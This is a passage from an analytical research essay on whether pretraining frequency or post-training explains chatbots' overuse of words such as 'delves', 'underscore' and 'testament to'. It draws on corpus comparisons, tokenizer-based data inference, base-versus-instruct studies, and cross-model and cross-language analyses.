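2. The hidden training text doesn't use the word so heavily that the training text as a whole reaches the model's rate.
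3. The word is also rare in the training passages most like the chats in which the model writes it.
4. If pretraining frequency caused the overuse, the word would be about as common in those passages as in the model's output.
5. Therefore, pretraining frequency does not explain the overuse.

The first premise holds, at least loosely, for "delves" and 15 other focal words, but not for "realm", "aligns", "boasts", "surpasses" and "surpassing", so the argument fails for those five.

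The fourth premise nearly defines the frequency explanation. It is compatible with a weaker idea, that pretraining makes a word modestly more likely and later training multiplies that advantage. The conclusion therefore rules out frequency as the whole explanation, but not as a contributing cause. The main disputes are over how much the hidden text differs from the corpora and which parts of the training text matter.

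### How common the word would have to be in the hidden text

Suppose a share a of the training text is unlike anything in the reference corpora, and the rest uses the word at r opm. For the whole to reach the model's rate R, the unseen text must use the word at

(R − (1 − a) × r) ÷ a

This formula also gave the rates regional writers would need, but here the unseen text can be of any kind. The last two columns below are calculated from Juzek and Ward's published table, with r set to the highest of the four corpus rates. All rates are in opm.

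| Word | ChatGPT-3.5 | Highest corpus | Needed in an unseen tenth | Needed in an unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 183.17 | 3.20 | 1,803 | 363 |
| intricate | 163.04 | 17.87 | 1,470 | 308 |
| underscores | 60.39 | 4.95 | 559 | 116 |
| underscore | 18.12 | 7.91 | 110 | 28 |
| realm | 10.74 | 11.53 | 3.6 | 10 |

An unseen tenth of the training data would have to contain "delves" once every 555 words, slightly more often than PubMed authors write "data". An unseen half would have to contain it about once every 2,750 words, still 113 times the arXiv rate.

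The unseen training text does not have to use "realm" unusually often. If the rest of the training text used the word as often as arXiv authors do, an unseen tenth could use it at less than a third of that rate. Even if the rest used it only as often as Wikipedia does, at 8.46 occurrences per million (opm), an unseen half would need a rate of only 13 opm.

Other researchers have also used public data to infer what hidden training data lack. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes tests in which models followed the rules of small invented languages. The paper reports a search of public corpora for related phrases and concludes "by reasonable induction" that the rules were probably absent from the training data. A few hidden documents containing the rules might undermine that conclusion, but a few hidden documents containing "delves" would not affect the argument about that word,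 because a rate of 183 opm means 183 million uses in a trillion words.

### What tokenizers reveal about the hidden text

Companies that keep their training text secret often publish the tokenizer, since customers need it to estimate what a request will cost. Developers usually build tokenizers with byte-pair encoding. A program starts with single bytes, finds the most frequent neighboring pair in a sample of text, merges it into one token, and repeats. The order of the merges therefore shows which pairs were most frequent in that sample.

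Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, used that record to estimate what the sample contained. Let αᵢ be the share of text of kind i, and cᵢ(p) how often the pair p occurs in text of that kind after the earlier merges. The pair m that the program merged next must satisfy

Σᵢ αᵢ × cᵢ(m) ≥ Σᵢ αᵢ × cᵢ(p) for every other pair p

Each merge adds more such conditions, and Hayase and colleagues looked for the shares that come closest to meeting them all. On known mixes of web pages, books, Wikipedia, code and academic papers, their estimates were typically off by one or two percentage points.

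"Data Mixture Inference" estimates that 63% of the sample behind GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code, and that books made up 7% to 26% of the sample for every tokenizer studied. The share of books matters because none of Juzek and Ward's four corpora is a book collection. Suppose books made up 26% of the training text and everything else used "delves" at 3.20 occurrences per million words (opm). For the overall rate to reach about 183 opm, the books would have to use the word at about 695 opm, or 70 times per 100,000-word book. If books made up only 7%, they would have to use it about 257 times per book.

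These shares describe the text used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the pretraining text. Hayase and colleagues regard them as a sign of the developer's priorities, since a company often designs a tokenizer with future models in mind.

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, try to estimate how often individual tokens appear in a hidden corpus. The program that builds a tokenizer gives low ID numbers to the tokens it forms early, which tend to be frequent. The relation between ID number and frequency is similar even for tokenizers built from quite different text, so Zhang and colleagues learn it from known text and apply it to the hidden corpus. In tests where they knew the true frequencies, the average error was as low as 3%, but it exceeded 30% in some tests that used a single, poorly matched kind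 of known text.

Even a 30% error would be trivial next to a factor of 57, so this method could be a useful check on "delves". But it works only for words that are single tokens, and it estimates a word's frequency in the text overall, not in abstracts or in answers to requests.

A model's weights may hold similar clues. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports hints of the pretraining data's makeup inside models whose data are public. OpenAI has not released ChatGPT-3.5's weights, and even with them, the frequencies of rare words would be hard to infer. When Liu and colleagues compared models' weights with token frequencies, they left out the rarest tokens because the frequencies of those tokens are hard to estimate.

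### Licensed, private and synthetic text

The undisclosed training text of closed models may include sources that no public corpus contains, and some of these would weaken the argument more than others.

Licensed text is probably the least troublesome. News archives, books and journals are mostly edited prose, like much of the text in public collections, so there is little reason to expect "delves" to be hundreds of times as common in them as in other writing.

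Private text is harder to judge because it could be almost anything. It might include a large collection of course descriptions or podcast blurbs, where "delves into" is probably common. If that collection made up 1% of the training text, "delves" would have to appear roughly once in every short blurb to explain the model's overuse of the word.

Synthetic text is the most serious problem, because a chatbot may use a word far more often than any human population does. Suppose 5% of a newer model's pretraining text is chatbot answers that contain "delves" at 183 opm, and the rest contains it at 3.20 opm. The overall rate would be only about 12 opm. But if nearly all the passages in which someone asks an assistant for an abstract came from chatbots, the rate in those passages would be close to 183 opm.

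Chatbot text can also enter pretraining data through ordinary web pages. Pew Research Center tracks 27 expressions typical of AI writing, including "delve", in a sample of 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl, all published after ChatGPT's release.

ChatGPT-3.5 predates most of this text, so the problem mainly concerns later models.

### Why only similar contexts may matter

The strongest defense of the frequency explanation is that a model predicts each word from its context, so overuse may depend on how often the word appears in contexts like those in which the chatbot writes it, rather than on its average rate over trillions of words. This defense doesn't require unusual hidden sources in the training data.

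Kim and colleagues' working hypothesis is that a pretrained model's predictions in context approximately match the patterns in its training data. Most long contexts occur too rarely for them to estimate those patterns directly for a whole corpus, so they used overall word frequencies as a rough substitute, much as researchers do when they compare a closed model with reference corpora.

When ChatGPT-3.5 began an abstract for Juzek and Ward, its context was a request for an abstract and some notes about a study. The web contains millions of abstracts, but probably few pages where someone makes such a request and receives a finished abstract. If those exchanges made up a millionth of the training text and contained "delves" at 183 opm, they would raise the overall rate by only 0.00018 opm, too little to detect by counting words in the whole text.

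The hidden-data calculation is no longer persuasive here, because it weights passages by length rather than by how much they affect the prediction. If the unseen exchanges had 95% of the influence on the model's choice of word, they would need a rate of only about 193 opm, however little text they contained.

But this reply also weakens the frequency explanation. If the training text contains many close precedents, someone with access could measure the word's rate in them. If it contains hardly any, the model has no reliable frequency to reproduce and must generalize from other kinds of text. In that case, the overuse might still come from pretraining, but not because the word was correspondingly common there.

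Some evidence suggests that chatbots don't simply follow the most similar human writing. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, studied a construction that rejects one description in favor of a grander one, as in "not a job but a calling". Three Claude models used it 33.5 times per 10,000 words in speeches, compared with 14.9 in human speeches. In informal answers to questions they used it 1.3 times per 10,000 words, compared with 8.2 in highly rated human answers on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites.

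Those human answers are arguably the closest ordinary equivalent to chatbot writing, yet the models used the construction only about a sixth as often. Boggia suspects that promotional web text contributes to the overuse elsewhere, but has not measured its effect. The samples were small, and neither difference would remain significant after correction for the seven genres tested.

### What matched texts can answer

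Using a corpus of the same genre partly addresses the similar-contexts reply. Once ChatGPT has written a few sentences of an abstract, the text before each new word looks much like a human abstract, and PubMed contains millions of those.

PubMed is a weaker match for an abstract's opening sentence, because the model has little context at that point beyond the request and the notes. Unfortunately, "delve" is especially common in opening sentences. In a separate experiment, Juzek and Ward had ChatGPT-3.5 write abstracts that used several focal words, and well over half of the abstracts had "delve" in the first sentence.

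Juzek came closer to matching the whole context, because GPT-4.1-mini and the journalists continued the same half-sentences. The ratio for "emphasize" was still 314. For these sentences at least, the defender can no longer argue that human text offers no close precedent.

Other gaps remain besides the instruction that only the model read. GPT-4.1-mini postdates ChatGPT, so its pretraining data may have included news stories that chatbots helped write. Juzek also ran it at a temperature of 0, which can greatly exaggerate a mild preference. If the model gave each word of a six-word phrase a probability of 40%, it would write the whole phrase 0.4% of the time (0.4⁶) at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0, it would write the phrase every time if each word was the top candidate, or 244 times as often.

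The real effect on "emphasize" must be smaller if other likely phrases also contain the word, but the stable rankings in Juzek's reruns don't rule out a large effect. We therefore can't treat the whole factor of 314 as a departure from training frequencies.

Another approach is to give a base model and its instruct version the same opening. Both had the same pretraining, so any lack of precedents should affect both. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026) reports such a comparison for Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B. The researchers gave each model openings written by people or by AI, then ran the continuations through GPTZero and Pangram, two programs that estimate whether a person wrote a text. The detectors rated the base model's writing much more human than the instruct model's in both families and with both kinds of opening.

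This makes it harder to attribute a chatbot's style to unusual contexts alone. But the detectors judge a text as a whole, so their scores don't show whether any particular word became more common.

### No evidence found and evidence against

A failed search counts against an explanation only if it would probably have succeeded had the explanation been true. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds after the search = odds before × P(result if true) ÷ P(result if false)

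In one version of the frequency explanation, "delves" is about as common in the whole training text as in ChatGPT's output. Suppose the chance of finding the word so rare in all four corpora is 2% if this version is true and 90% if it is false. Someone who began with even odds should then give this version a probability of about 2%.

Even if the version in which only close precedents matter were true, the word might easily be rare in all four corpora. If the chance of that is 60% when this version is true and 90% when it is false, finding the word rare in all four lowers the version's probability only from 50% to 40%. These chances are invented, but they show how the same counts can be strong evidence against one version and weak evidence against another.

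Juzek and Ward are suitably careful. They write that low rates in human text "cast doubt" on the idea that the training data explain the overuse, and that the focal words are "probably not" overrepresented in those data. In their summary, they say they "fail to find evidence" that training data, architecture or algorithms are the cause.

Their searches were not equally thorough. They used corpus counts to test the role of training data fairly directly. To test architecture and algorithms, they wanted to compare versions of a model that differed in a single design choice, but they knew of no developer that had released such versions, so they compared two Llama models, a much less direct test. Despite the negative results, they write, "we suspect that these factors do influence the lexical choices of LLMs", and they include training data among the factors.

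Later papers have made the result sound more definite. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites Juzek and Ward for the statement that the overuse "is not explained by" architecture, algorithm choices or training data. Juzek and Ward failed to find evidence for these three causes, which does not rule them out.

*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* also overstates the result. According to its summary, Juzek and Ward concluded that preference training is the most likely origin of words such as "delve" and "explore". Their first study found only mixed evidence for preference training, and "explore" is not one of the 21 focal words. Boggia more accurately describes the study as consistent with a role for preference training but inconclusive.

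### Verdicts for different kinds of word

The comparison supports different verdicts for different words, even within ChatGPT-3.5's vocabulary.

| Words | ChatGPT-3.5's rate ÷ highest corpus rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| delves, advancements, emphasizing, underscores, intricate | 9 to 57 | Overall frequency in pretraining is very unlikely to explain the overuse. A few close precedents with very high rates remain possible. |
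| groundbreaking, delve, underscore | 2.3 to 6.6 | Frequency is doubtful as the whole cause, but a large source missing from the corpora could account for much of the excess. |
| realm, aligns, surpassing, surpasses | 0.4 to 1.0 | The comparison gives no reason to reject frequency as the cause. |
| boasts | 0.4 | The word is common enough in news, but a model that matched its training data would not use it so often in biomedical abstracts. |

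The conclusion about "realm" and the three words grouped with it depends on the baseline. ChatGPT-3.5 uses them 3.6 to 4.7 times as often as PubMed authors do, so they belong one row higher if only biomedical abstracts count as a fair comparison.

The test is mostly inconclusive for plain words such as "these" and "results". ChatGPT-3.5 uses "results" 1.7 times as often as arXiv authors do. An unseen half of the training text could explain that difference if "results" were about 2.5 times as common there as in arXiv papers, and a different mix of genres might be enough to produce that rate.

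When a word appears far more often in a newer model's output than in human text from before 2022, that is good evidence that the habit did not begin with ordinary human usage. "Emphasize" in GPT-4.1-mini is a likely example. The excess is much weaker evidence about how common the word was in the model's pretraining data, because that data may include text by earlier chatbots that already used the word often.

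## Comparing models: before and after post-training, across versions and across languages

A base model and its instruct version share their pretraining text. If the instruct model uses a word thirty times as often as its base model, that text alone can't explain the difference, whatever it contains. Researchers can therefore measure the effect of post-training without a reference corpus. In most of these comparisons, post-training makes showy words much more common, but one study found heavy use of "delve into" in a base model.

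Outsiders can't run this test on the leading closed models because the developers don't release the base models. They can only compare finished chatbots across versions, companies and languages, which gives weaker evidence.

### What a shared pretraining can rule out

Comparing a base model with its instruct version isolates the post-training effect, one of the four factors in the overuse ratio. This effect is a word's rate in the instruct model divided by its rate in the base model. Adding matching human text to the comparison makes the result easier to interpret.

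| Base model compared with people | Instruct model compared with base model | Likeliest source of the overuse |
|---|---|---|
| About the same rate | Much higher | Post-training |
| Much higher | About the same | Pretraining or decoding |
| Higher | Higher still | Both |

Finding that a base model already overuses a word would not be enough to confirm the frequency explanation, because a low sampling temperature or poor learning of the word's contexts can also cause overuse. Even if the overuse appears only after post-training, pretraining could still have contributed, since post-training may amplify a slight preference the base model already had for the word.

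The base and instruct models also rarely get the same input. Researchers usually have to tell an instruct model to continue a text, while a base model needs only the text. Part of any difference in their output may come from the instruction.

### The entropy test with Llama 2

Juzek and Ward first compared a base model with its instruct version without having either write anything. They gave Meta's Llama 2 their 10,000 human abstracts and then ChatGPT-3.5's versions of them, and calculated the average entropy per word. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities over the tokens v that could come next:

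H = −Σᵥ p(v | c) × log p(v | c)

Entropy is 0 when the model gives one token a probability of 100%, and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Juzek and Ward treat a higher average entropy as a sign that the text "surprised" the model more. They later repeated the test with Llama 3 and 3.1.

| Model | Human abstracts | ChatGPT-3.5's abstracts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 1.616 | 1.633 | +0.017 |
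| Llama 2, chat | 1.051 | 0.886 | −0.165 |
| Llama 3, base | 1.862 | 1.928 | +0.066 |
| Llama 3, chat | 1.174 | 1.165 | −0.009 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 1.854 | 1.838 | −0.016 |
| Llama 3.1, chat | 1.731 | 1.653 | −0.078 |

Post-training lowered the entropy of both kinds of text, but it lowered that of ChatGPT's text more. The difference between the two shifted by 0.182 in Llama 2, 0.075 in Llama 3 and 0.062 in Llama 3.1. The base and post-trained versions of each model share the same architecture and pretraining, so the shift must come from fine-tuning or preference training.

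However, the test provides almost no evidence about individual words. The 21 focal words together make up only about 1,100 of every million words in ChatGPT's abstracts. For them to lower the average entropy by 0.182 on their own, each occurrence would have to lower the entropy at its position by about 165 on average. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, entropy can't exceed 15, even measured in bits, so nearly all of the shift must come from other features of ChatGPT's prose, such as sentence structure or more ordinary vocabulary. Juzek and Ward acknowledge that they can't attribute the result to the focal words.

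### Which words Llama's post-training made more common

In their follow-up, Juzek and Ward cut 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 in half and gave each first half to the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2-3B, with the request "Continue the following academic article". Each model produced more than two million words. The table gives some of the largest increases in word frequency from base to instruct, in opm, with the approximate number of times the base model used each word.

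| Word | Base model | Uses by the base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 1 | 51.4 |
| necessitate | 0.6 | 1 | 9.6 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 2 | 40.1 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 4 | 119.2 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 7 | 124.9 |
| secondly | 6.1 | 10 | 103.4 |

The base model used 14 of the 19 words in the published list of top increases only about once each, so their exact ratios mean little. The ratio for "underscore", 29, is more reliable because the base model used the word seven times, but with sampling error the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 73.

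The base model also used "underscore" less than people do. In PubMed abstracts from 2020, "underscore", "underscores" and "underscoring" together occur at 14.6 opm, more than three times the base model's rate for the whole verb. The models were writing the second halves of abstracts, where authors state their conclusions and probably use the verb even more. Some of the shortfall may come from passages where the base model drifted from the style of an abstract. Even so, a base model whose pretraining text was full of "underscore" should not use it less than biomedical authors do.

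Juzek and Ward also collected 32 words that earlier studies had linked to chatbots, including all 21 focal words. Llama's instruct model used 28 of them more often than its base model did. The earlier studies mostly concerned ChatGPT, so the same pattern appears in another company's model.

The instruct model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of those were also significantly more common in its text than in the real second halves of the abstracts. This is roughly what we would expect if the base model used these words at about human rates or below. But the method can't find words that both models overuse equally, because it selects words by the difference between the two.

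Meta's post-training included instruction tuning and safety training as well as preference training, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause, since they know of no evidence that the other stages lead to overuse.

### Six model families

Juzek and colleagues later looked for words that base models already overuse. They applied the split-halves method to six pairs of models, from the Falcon, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Yi families, using PubMed abstracts and 50-token windows. With H, B and I as the shares of human, base-model and instruct-model windows that contain a word, their score for the effect of post-training is

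min(I − H, I − B) − max(0, B − H)

The score is the instruct model's lead over people or the base model, whichever is closer, minus any lead the base model already had over people. If a word appears in 10% of human windows, 12% of the base model's and 20% of the instruct model's, the score is (20 − 12) − (12 − 10) = 6 percentage points.

The table shows how far the models exceeded people on average, in percentage points.

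| Word | Base models | Instruct models | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| result | 13.2 | under 4.4 | not in the top 20 |
| suggest | 9.6 | 9.3 | not in the top 20 |
| these | 2.2 | 16.2 | 11.2 |
| furthermore | 2.0 or less | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| highlight | 2.0 or less | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| crucial | 2.0 or less | 5.3 | 5.2 |

Almost all of the overuse of "furthermore", "highlight" and "crucial" arose after pretraining. But the base models overused "suggest" just as much as the post-trained models did, and post-training removed most of the excess of "result".

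The base models used "suggest" far more often than the authors did when finishing the same abstracts. The temperature of 0 is a likelier cause than pretraining frequency, because it exaggerates stock phrases such as "these results suggest that". The overuse of "suggest" therefore shouldn't count as a success for the frequency explanation.

Over all words, the instruct models' vocabulary was closer to people's than the base models' was in five of the six families, with Llama the exception. But for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs alone, the base models were closer in four of the six. Researchers who count only showy words will therefore get a worse impression of post-training than those who count all words.

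The score is of little use for words as rare as "delve", because it uses differences between shares, not ratios. Many of these abstracts were probably also in the models' pretraining data. If post-training makes a model less likely to reproduce text from pretraining, the instruct model's word choice would move away from the original ending even if post-training favored no particular word. Juzek and colleagues think this overlap with the pretraining data is unlikely to explain the differences between base and instruct models.

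### "Testament to" in a wider range of writing

Scientific abstracts are a narrow genre. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, used 500 British English texts of many kinds, all written before ChatGPT. They gave the first 500 words of each text to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and kept the rest, usually about 1,500 words, for comparison.

"Testament to" occurs 222 times per million words in the models' continuations and 7 times per million in the human corpus. Nearly three quarters of the models' uses are part of the longer phrase "a testament to the", which never occurs in the human corpus. The phrase is common in instruct models from different companies but rare or absent in the base models.

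The base version of Llama 3.1 405B wrote about 450,000 words for the corpus. In that many words, it would have used "testament to" about 100 times at the models' average rate and about three times at the human rate. This sample is large enough to show that the base model does not overuse the phrase as much as the models do on average, but too small to show whether its rate matches the human rate.

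The other base model is OpenAI's davinci-002, which resembles the original GPT-3. Its training cutoff is close to ChatGPT-3.5's, which is rare among publicly available OpenAI base models, but nobody outside the company knows how similar the two models' pretraining data were.

The input again differed. The base models received only the opening text, while Milička and colleagues asked the instruct models for at least five thousand words "in the same manner and style". The length request may have encouraged padding, but the style request should have reduced the overuse, if it had any effect.

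Milička and colleagues suggest that "testament to" spread because developers fine-tune their models on text from other companies' models. If so, an instruct model could pick up the phrase from a fairly small set of example answers, even if the phrase was rare in its pretraining text.

### A study that found no effect of post-training

Mahapatra reached the opposite conclusion by studying 24 features of style, including headers, bullet points, punctuation and phrases like "delve into". For each model, Mahapatra divided the rate of each feature by its rate in human text and averaged the ratios. The study includes four pairs of base and instruct models.

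| Pair | Base model's average ratio | Instruct model's average ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | 0.46 |

None of the differences is significant, and Mahapatra concludes that post-training doesn't cause the "AI voice". The figures don't justify such a strong conclusion. In three of the four pairs, the instruct model's average was at least twice the base model's, and in the OLMo pair it was thirteen times as high. The test has very little power because the ratios vary so widely from one feature to the next. Four pairs are also too few to establish a trend across models. Even if the average had risen in all four, a simple sign test would give p = 0.125.

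The averages also depend heavily on the human baseline. More than 80% of the OLMo instruct model's average comes from headers, which it used about 2,100 times as often as they appear in its baseline, a sample of Dolma. Mahapatra compared the Llama and Mistral models with a sample of the Pile, where headers were about 800 times as common as in the Dolma sample. Against the Pile sample, the OLMo model's ratio for headers would have been only 2.6.

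The Mistral pair isn't a clean comparison either, because the base model is version 0.3 and the instruct model version 0.2.

The finding about "delve into" is harder to dismiss. Llama-3.1-8B's base model used the phrase 178 times as often as the Pile sample. Its instruct version had no ratio above 87 for any feature, so it used "delve into" at most half as often as the base model. This comparison doesn't depend on the Pile, because both ratios have the same baseline, which cancels out. In this model, at least, post-training didn't introduce the phrase and probably made it rarer.

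The base model may have learned "delve into" from chatbots. Milička and colleagues give December 2023 as the cutoff for the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a year after ChatGPT's release. By then, AI was writing more than a third of new online articles, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). Mahapatra's prompts, such as "Discuss the challenges and opportunities of renewable energy adoption," also resemble requests to a chatbot. A base model trained on pages where chatbots answer such requests could well continue in the same style. That might be why this base model overused "delve into" while the base models that continued human prose rarely used "testament to".

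Pythia-410M offers a partial check because its training text, the Pile, predates ChatGPT. If a formal request were enough to cause the overuse, Pythia should have shown it too when given the same 15 prompts. Its average ratio was only 1.13, and its highest ratio for any feature was 6.25.

This fits the idea that newer base models learned the style from chatbots, but Pythia differs from Llama-3.1-8B in other ways. It has about a twentieth as many parameters and may be worse at writing the essay a prompt asks for. Large errors in opposite directions can also produce an average near 1, and 15 of Pythia's 24 features were more than 10% away from their baseline. Pythia's rate for "delve into" is very uncertain because Pythia wrote at most about a million tokens, and a single use in a million tokens would be 1.6 times the Pile's rate.

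### How overused words change between versions

For closed models, the nearest substitute for a base-instruct comparison is to give the same task to successive versions. Juzek and Ward had GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model, write abstracts from the summaries in their ChatGPT-3.5 study. Rates are in opm.

| Word | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| underscore | 18.12 | 1,365.08 | × 75 |
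| underscores | 60.39 | 1,048.94 | × 17 |
| garnered | 20.80 | 173.21 | × 8.3 |
| realm | 10.74 | 54.51 | × 5.1 |
| intricate | 163.04 | 316.14 | × 1.9 |
| delve | 19.46 | 18.17 | × 0.93 |
| patients | 4,416.82 | 3,936.56 | × 0.89 |
| showcases | 28.85 | 4.24 | × 0.15 |
| delves | 183.17 | 23.01 | × 0.13 |

GPT-4o-mini used "underscore" more than once in every four 200-word abstracts. That is 173 times the highest rate in the four reference corpora, compared with 2.3 times for GPT-3.5. GPT-4o-mini also used "realm" almost five times as often as arXiv authors do, whereas GPT-3.5 used it no more often than they do.

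If pretraining frequency caused these changes, "underscore" would have to be about 75 times as common in GPT-4o-mini's training text as in GPT-3.5's, at least in the relevant contexts, and "delves" one-eighth as common. Human writing can't have changed that much between the two models. Text from ChatGPT-3.5 in the newer model's pretraining data doesn't explain the changes either, because it would have raised the frequency of "delves" much more than that of "underscore". A change in post-training is a far more natural explanation.

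The comparison has some flaws. GPT-4o-mini also received the instruction "You are a world-leading scientist", and it worked from summaries that GPT-3.5 had written. A smaller check with GPT-4o, which included a prompt giving it the plainer role of a helpful assistant, gave similar results. Juzek and Ward add that OpenAI may have intervened deliberately, or that raters may have grown tired of "delve".

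Most of the vocabulary is steadier than the focal words. Juzek ranked the words that GPT-4.1-mini overuses in news writing and compared the ranking with those of older OpenAI models. The Spearman correlations were 0.918 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.857 with GPT-4, 0.930 with GPT-4 Turbo and 0.956 with GPT-4o. These high figures are compatible with drastic changes in a few words. The correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

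where d is the difference between a word's two ranks and n is the number of words. Each comparison covered roughly 1,200 words, so one word could drop from first place to last and lower the correlation by only about 0.005.

The vocabulary of newer models also changes quickly between versions. Druck compared 10,000 human articles with 90,000 on the same topics by nine models, and counted a word or phrase as a "tell" if a model used it at least twice as often as people did and it was common enough to measure. GPT-6 Astra has about 3,700 tells, slightly more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 45% of the tells found in either model occur in both. Sol uses "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra uses "need not" 17 times as often as Sol.

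The 45% figure probably understates the overlap. If one model uses a word 2.1 times as often as people do and the other uses it 1.9 times as often, the word counts as a tell only for the first model, even though the difference is trivial. But the changes in "in addition" and "need not" are too large for the threshold to explain.

In an update on October 1, Druck added Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released nine days earlier. It has 2,548 tells, 4% fewer than Opus 5. "Is genuinely" is 26 times as common in Opus 5's articles as in Opus 5.5's, while "can help you" is eight times as common in Opus 5.5's. Opus 5.5 uses em dashes 99% less often than Opus 5.

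Human writing on the web almost certainly didn't change that much between two successive model versions. If the versions have different base models, Anthropic could in principle have removed em dashes from the newer one's pretraining data, but changing the post-training would be much easier.

Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, reports that Claude's overall divergence from human word frequencies fell from 0.064 in Opus 5 to 0.052 in Opus 5.5, while GPT's rose 8% from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Words typical of AI have become about twice as common on the web since early 2023, according to Pew Research Center. If pretraining frequencies determined these models' word choice, one might expect both companies' models to move away from human writing of the years before ChatGPT, but only the GPT models did. Two pairs of models are too few to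 support a firm conclusion. According to Franzen, every model also received the same fixed prompt, with no request to imitate people or avoid known signs of AI writing, so other prompts might give different results.

### Agreement between companies

Competing developers train their models on much of the same public text, including Common Crawl. If pretraining frequency were the main cause of overuse, these models should overuse roughly the same words. Juzek found a correlation of 0.85 between the English rankings for GPT-4.1-mini and a Claude Haiku model, but only 0.46 between GPT-4.1-mini and a Gemini Flash model.

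The high correlation with Haiku fits the frequency explanation, but it fits other explanations just as well. The two companies' human raters may have similar tastes, or text from one company's chatbot may have ended up in the other's training data. The low correlation with Gemini is somewhat harder to explain by frequency, unless Google's private sources or filtering made its pretraining text very different.

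Both figures probably overstate how much the models have in common, because each ranking divides a model's rate by the human rate. A word that happens to be missing from the human endings will rank high for every model compared with them. "Additionally" is an example, since the way Juzek cut the sentences lowered its human count to zero. Such errors raise the correlation even between models with nothing else in common.

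Other comparisons also found habits specific to one company. In Druck's study, 65% of the tells occur in only one model family. A Scientific American analysis of texts about diabetes found that a sample of Gemini's writing was much closer to Gemini's other texts (a distance of 0.84) than to ChatGPT's (1.45). ChatGPT tended to use clinical phrases such as "blood glucose levels".

These differences don't rule out pretraining as a cause, because nobody outside the companies knows how much their data differ. But the differences make it unlikely that the models simply reproduce the word frequencies of the web, the part of the data they share.

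### Agreement between languages

Juzek also listed the 200 content words that GPT-4.1-mini overused most in each of 34 languages. Three meanings kept recurring:

- Verbs such as "emphasize" or "highlight" in 24 languages
- Nouns such as "importance" or "priority" in 20
- Adjectives such as "innovative" or "groundbreaking" in 18

Chance can't explain the result for "emphasize". In English, about 3,900 words were common enough in the model's output to be ranked, so the top 200 are roughly 5% of them. If every language had three such verbs and only chance put them in the top 200, about five of the 34 languages would have at least one there. However, Juzek chose the three meanings after looking at the lists, which favors striking cases.

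A second test avoids that problem. Juzek took the 20 most overused English words and, for each one, found the closest match in the other languages' top 200, using a program that estimates similarity of meaning. The average similarity was 0.730, compared with 0.668 for randomly chosen English words (p = 0.006).

The frequency explanation would have to account for each language separately. Verbs meaning "emphasize" would have to be far more common in Bulgarian pretraining text than in Bulgarian journalism, and likewise for Turkish, Chinese and the rest. That is possible, for example if such verbs are unusually common in press releases and on company websites in every language, but a single cause that affects all the languages at once seems more likely.

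Juzek suggests three possible causes, which could work together: the languages may share one post-training stage, English may dominate the pretraining text, and the model may represent words with similar meanings in similar ways. If English dominates, pretraining would still matter, because a habit from English text could carry over into Bulgarian even if the Bulgarian verb was not especially common in the data. The English habit would still need an explanation.

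Eight of the ten languages without an overused "emphasize" verb are Asian, including Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Persian. The overuse might carry over less easily to languages further from English, but the lists are too noisy to be sure. For example, Croatian has such a verb in its top 200 and Serbian does not, although speakers of the two languages understand each other easily.

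## Checking the answer where the training data are public

The developer of a fully open model publishes the training text as well as the weights, so no stand-ins for that text are needed. As of December 2026, however, nobody appears to have published a study comparing how often "delve" or any other focal word occurs in such text and in the model's output. The closest studies cover sentence patterns, which one model seems to have learned in pretraining, and a stock chatbot phrase that is far more common in post-training data.

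The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models are the main fully open family. Ettinger and colleagues released Olmo 3's training data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) from every stage.

### How to count a word in trillions of tokens

Scanning trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, avoid this by sorting the text once in advance. Their program treats every position in the corpus as the start of a passage and lists the positions in the alphabetical order of those passages. Such a list is called a suffix array. For the text "to delve or not to delve", it looks like this:

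| Line | Starts at word | Passage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | delve |
| 2 | 2 | delve or not to delve |
| 3 | 4 | not to delve |
| 4 | 3 | or not to delve |
| 5 | 5 | to delve |
| 6 | 1 | to delve or not to delve |

Passages that begin with the same words are next to each other. To count "to delve", the program only has to find the first and last matching lines, here 5 and 6. It finds each one by repeatedly halving the list, so 4.6 trillion lines take only about 42 steps. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. But the index needs 7 bytes of storage per token, or about 32 terabytes for 4.6 trillion tokens.

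Researchers can use such an index without building one. According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, its public service covers the full training data of OLMo 2 32B Instruct, which is 4.61 trillion tokens. Infini-gram mini, a compressed version, can count phrases in a 2025 release of Common Crawl, according to its own *API Endpoint*.

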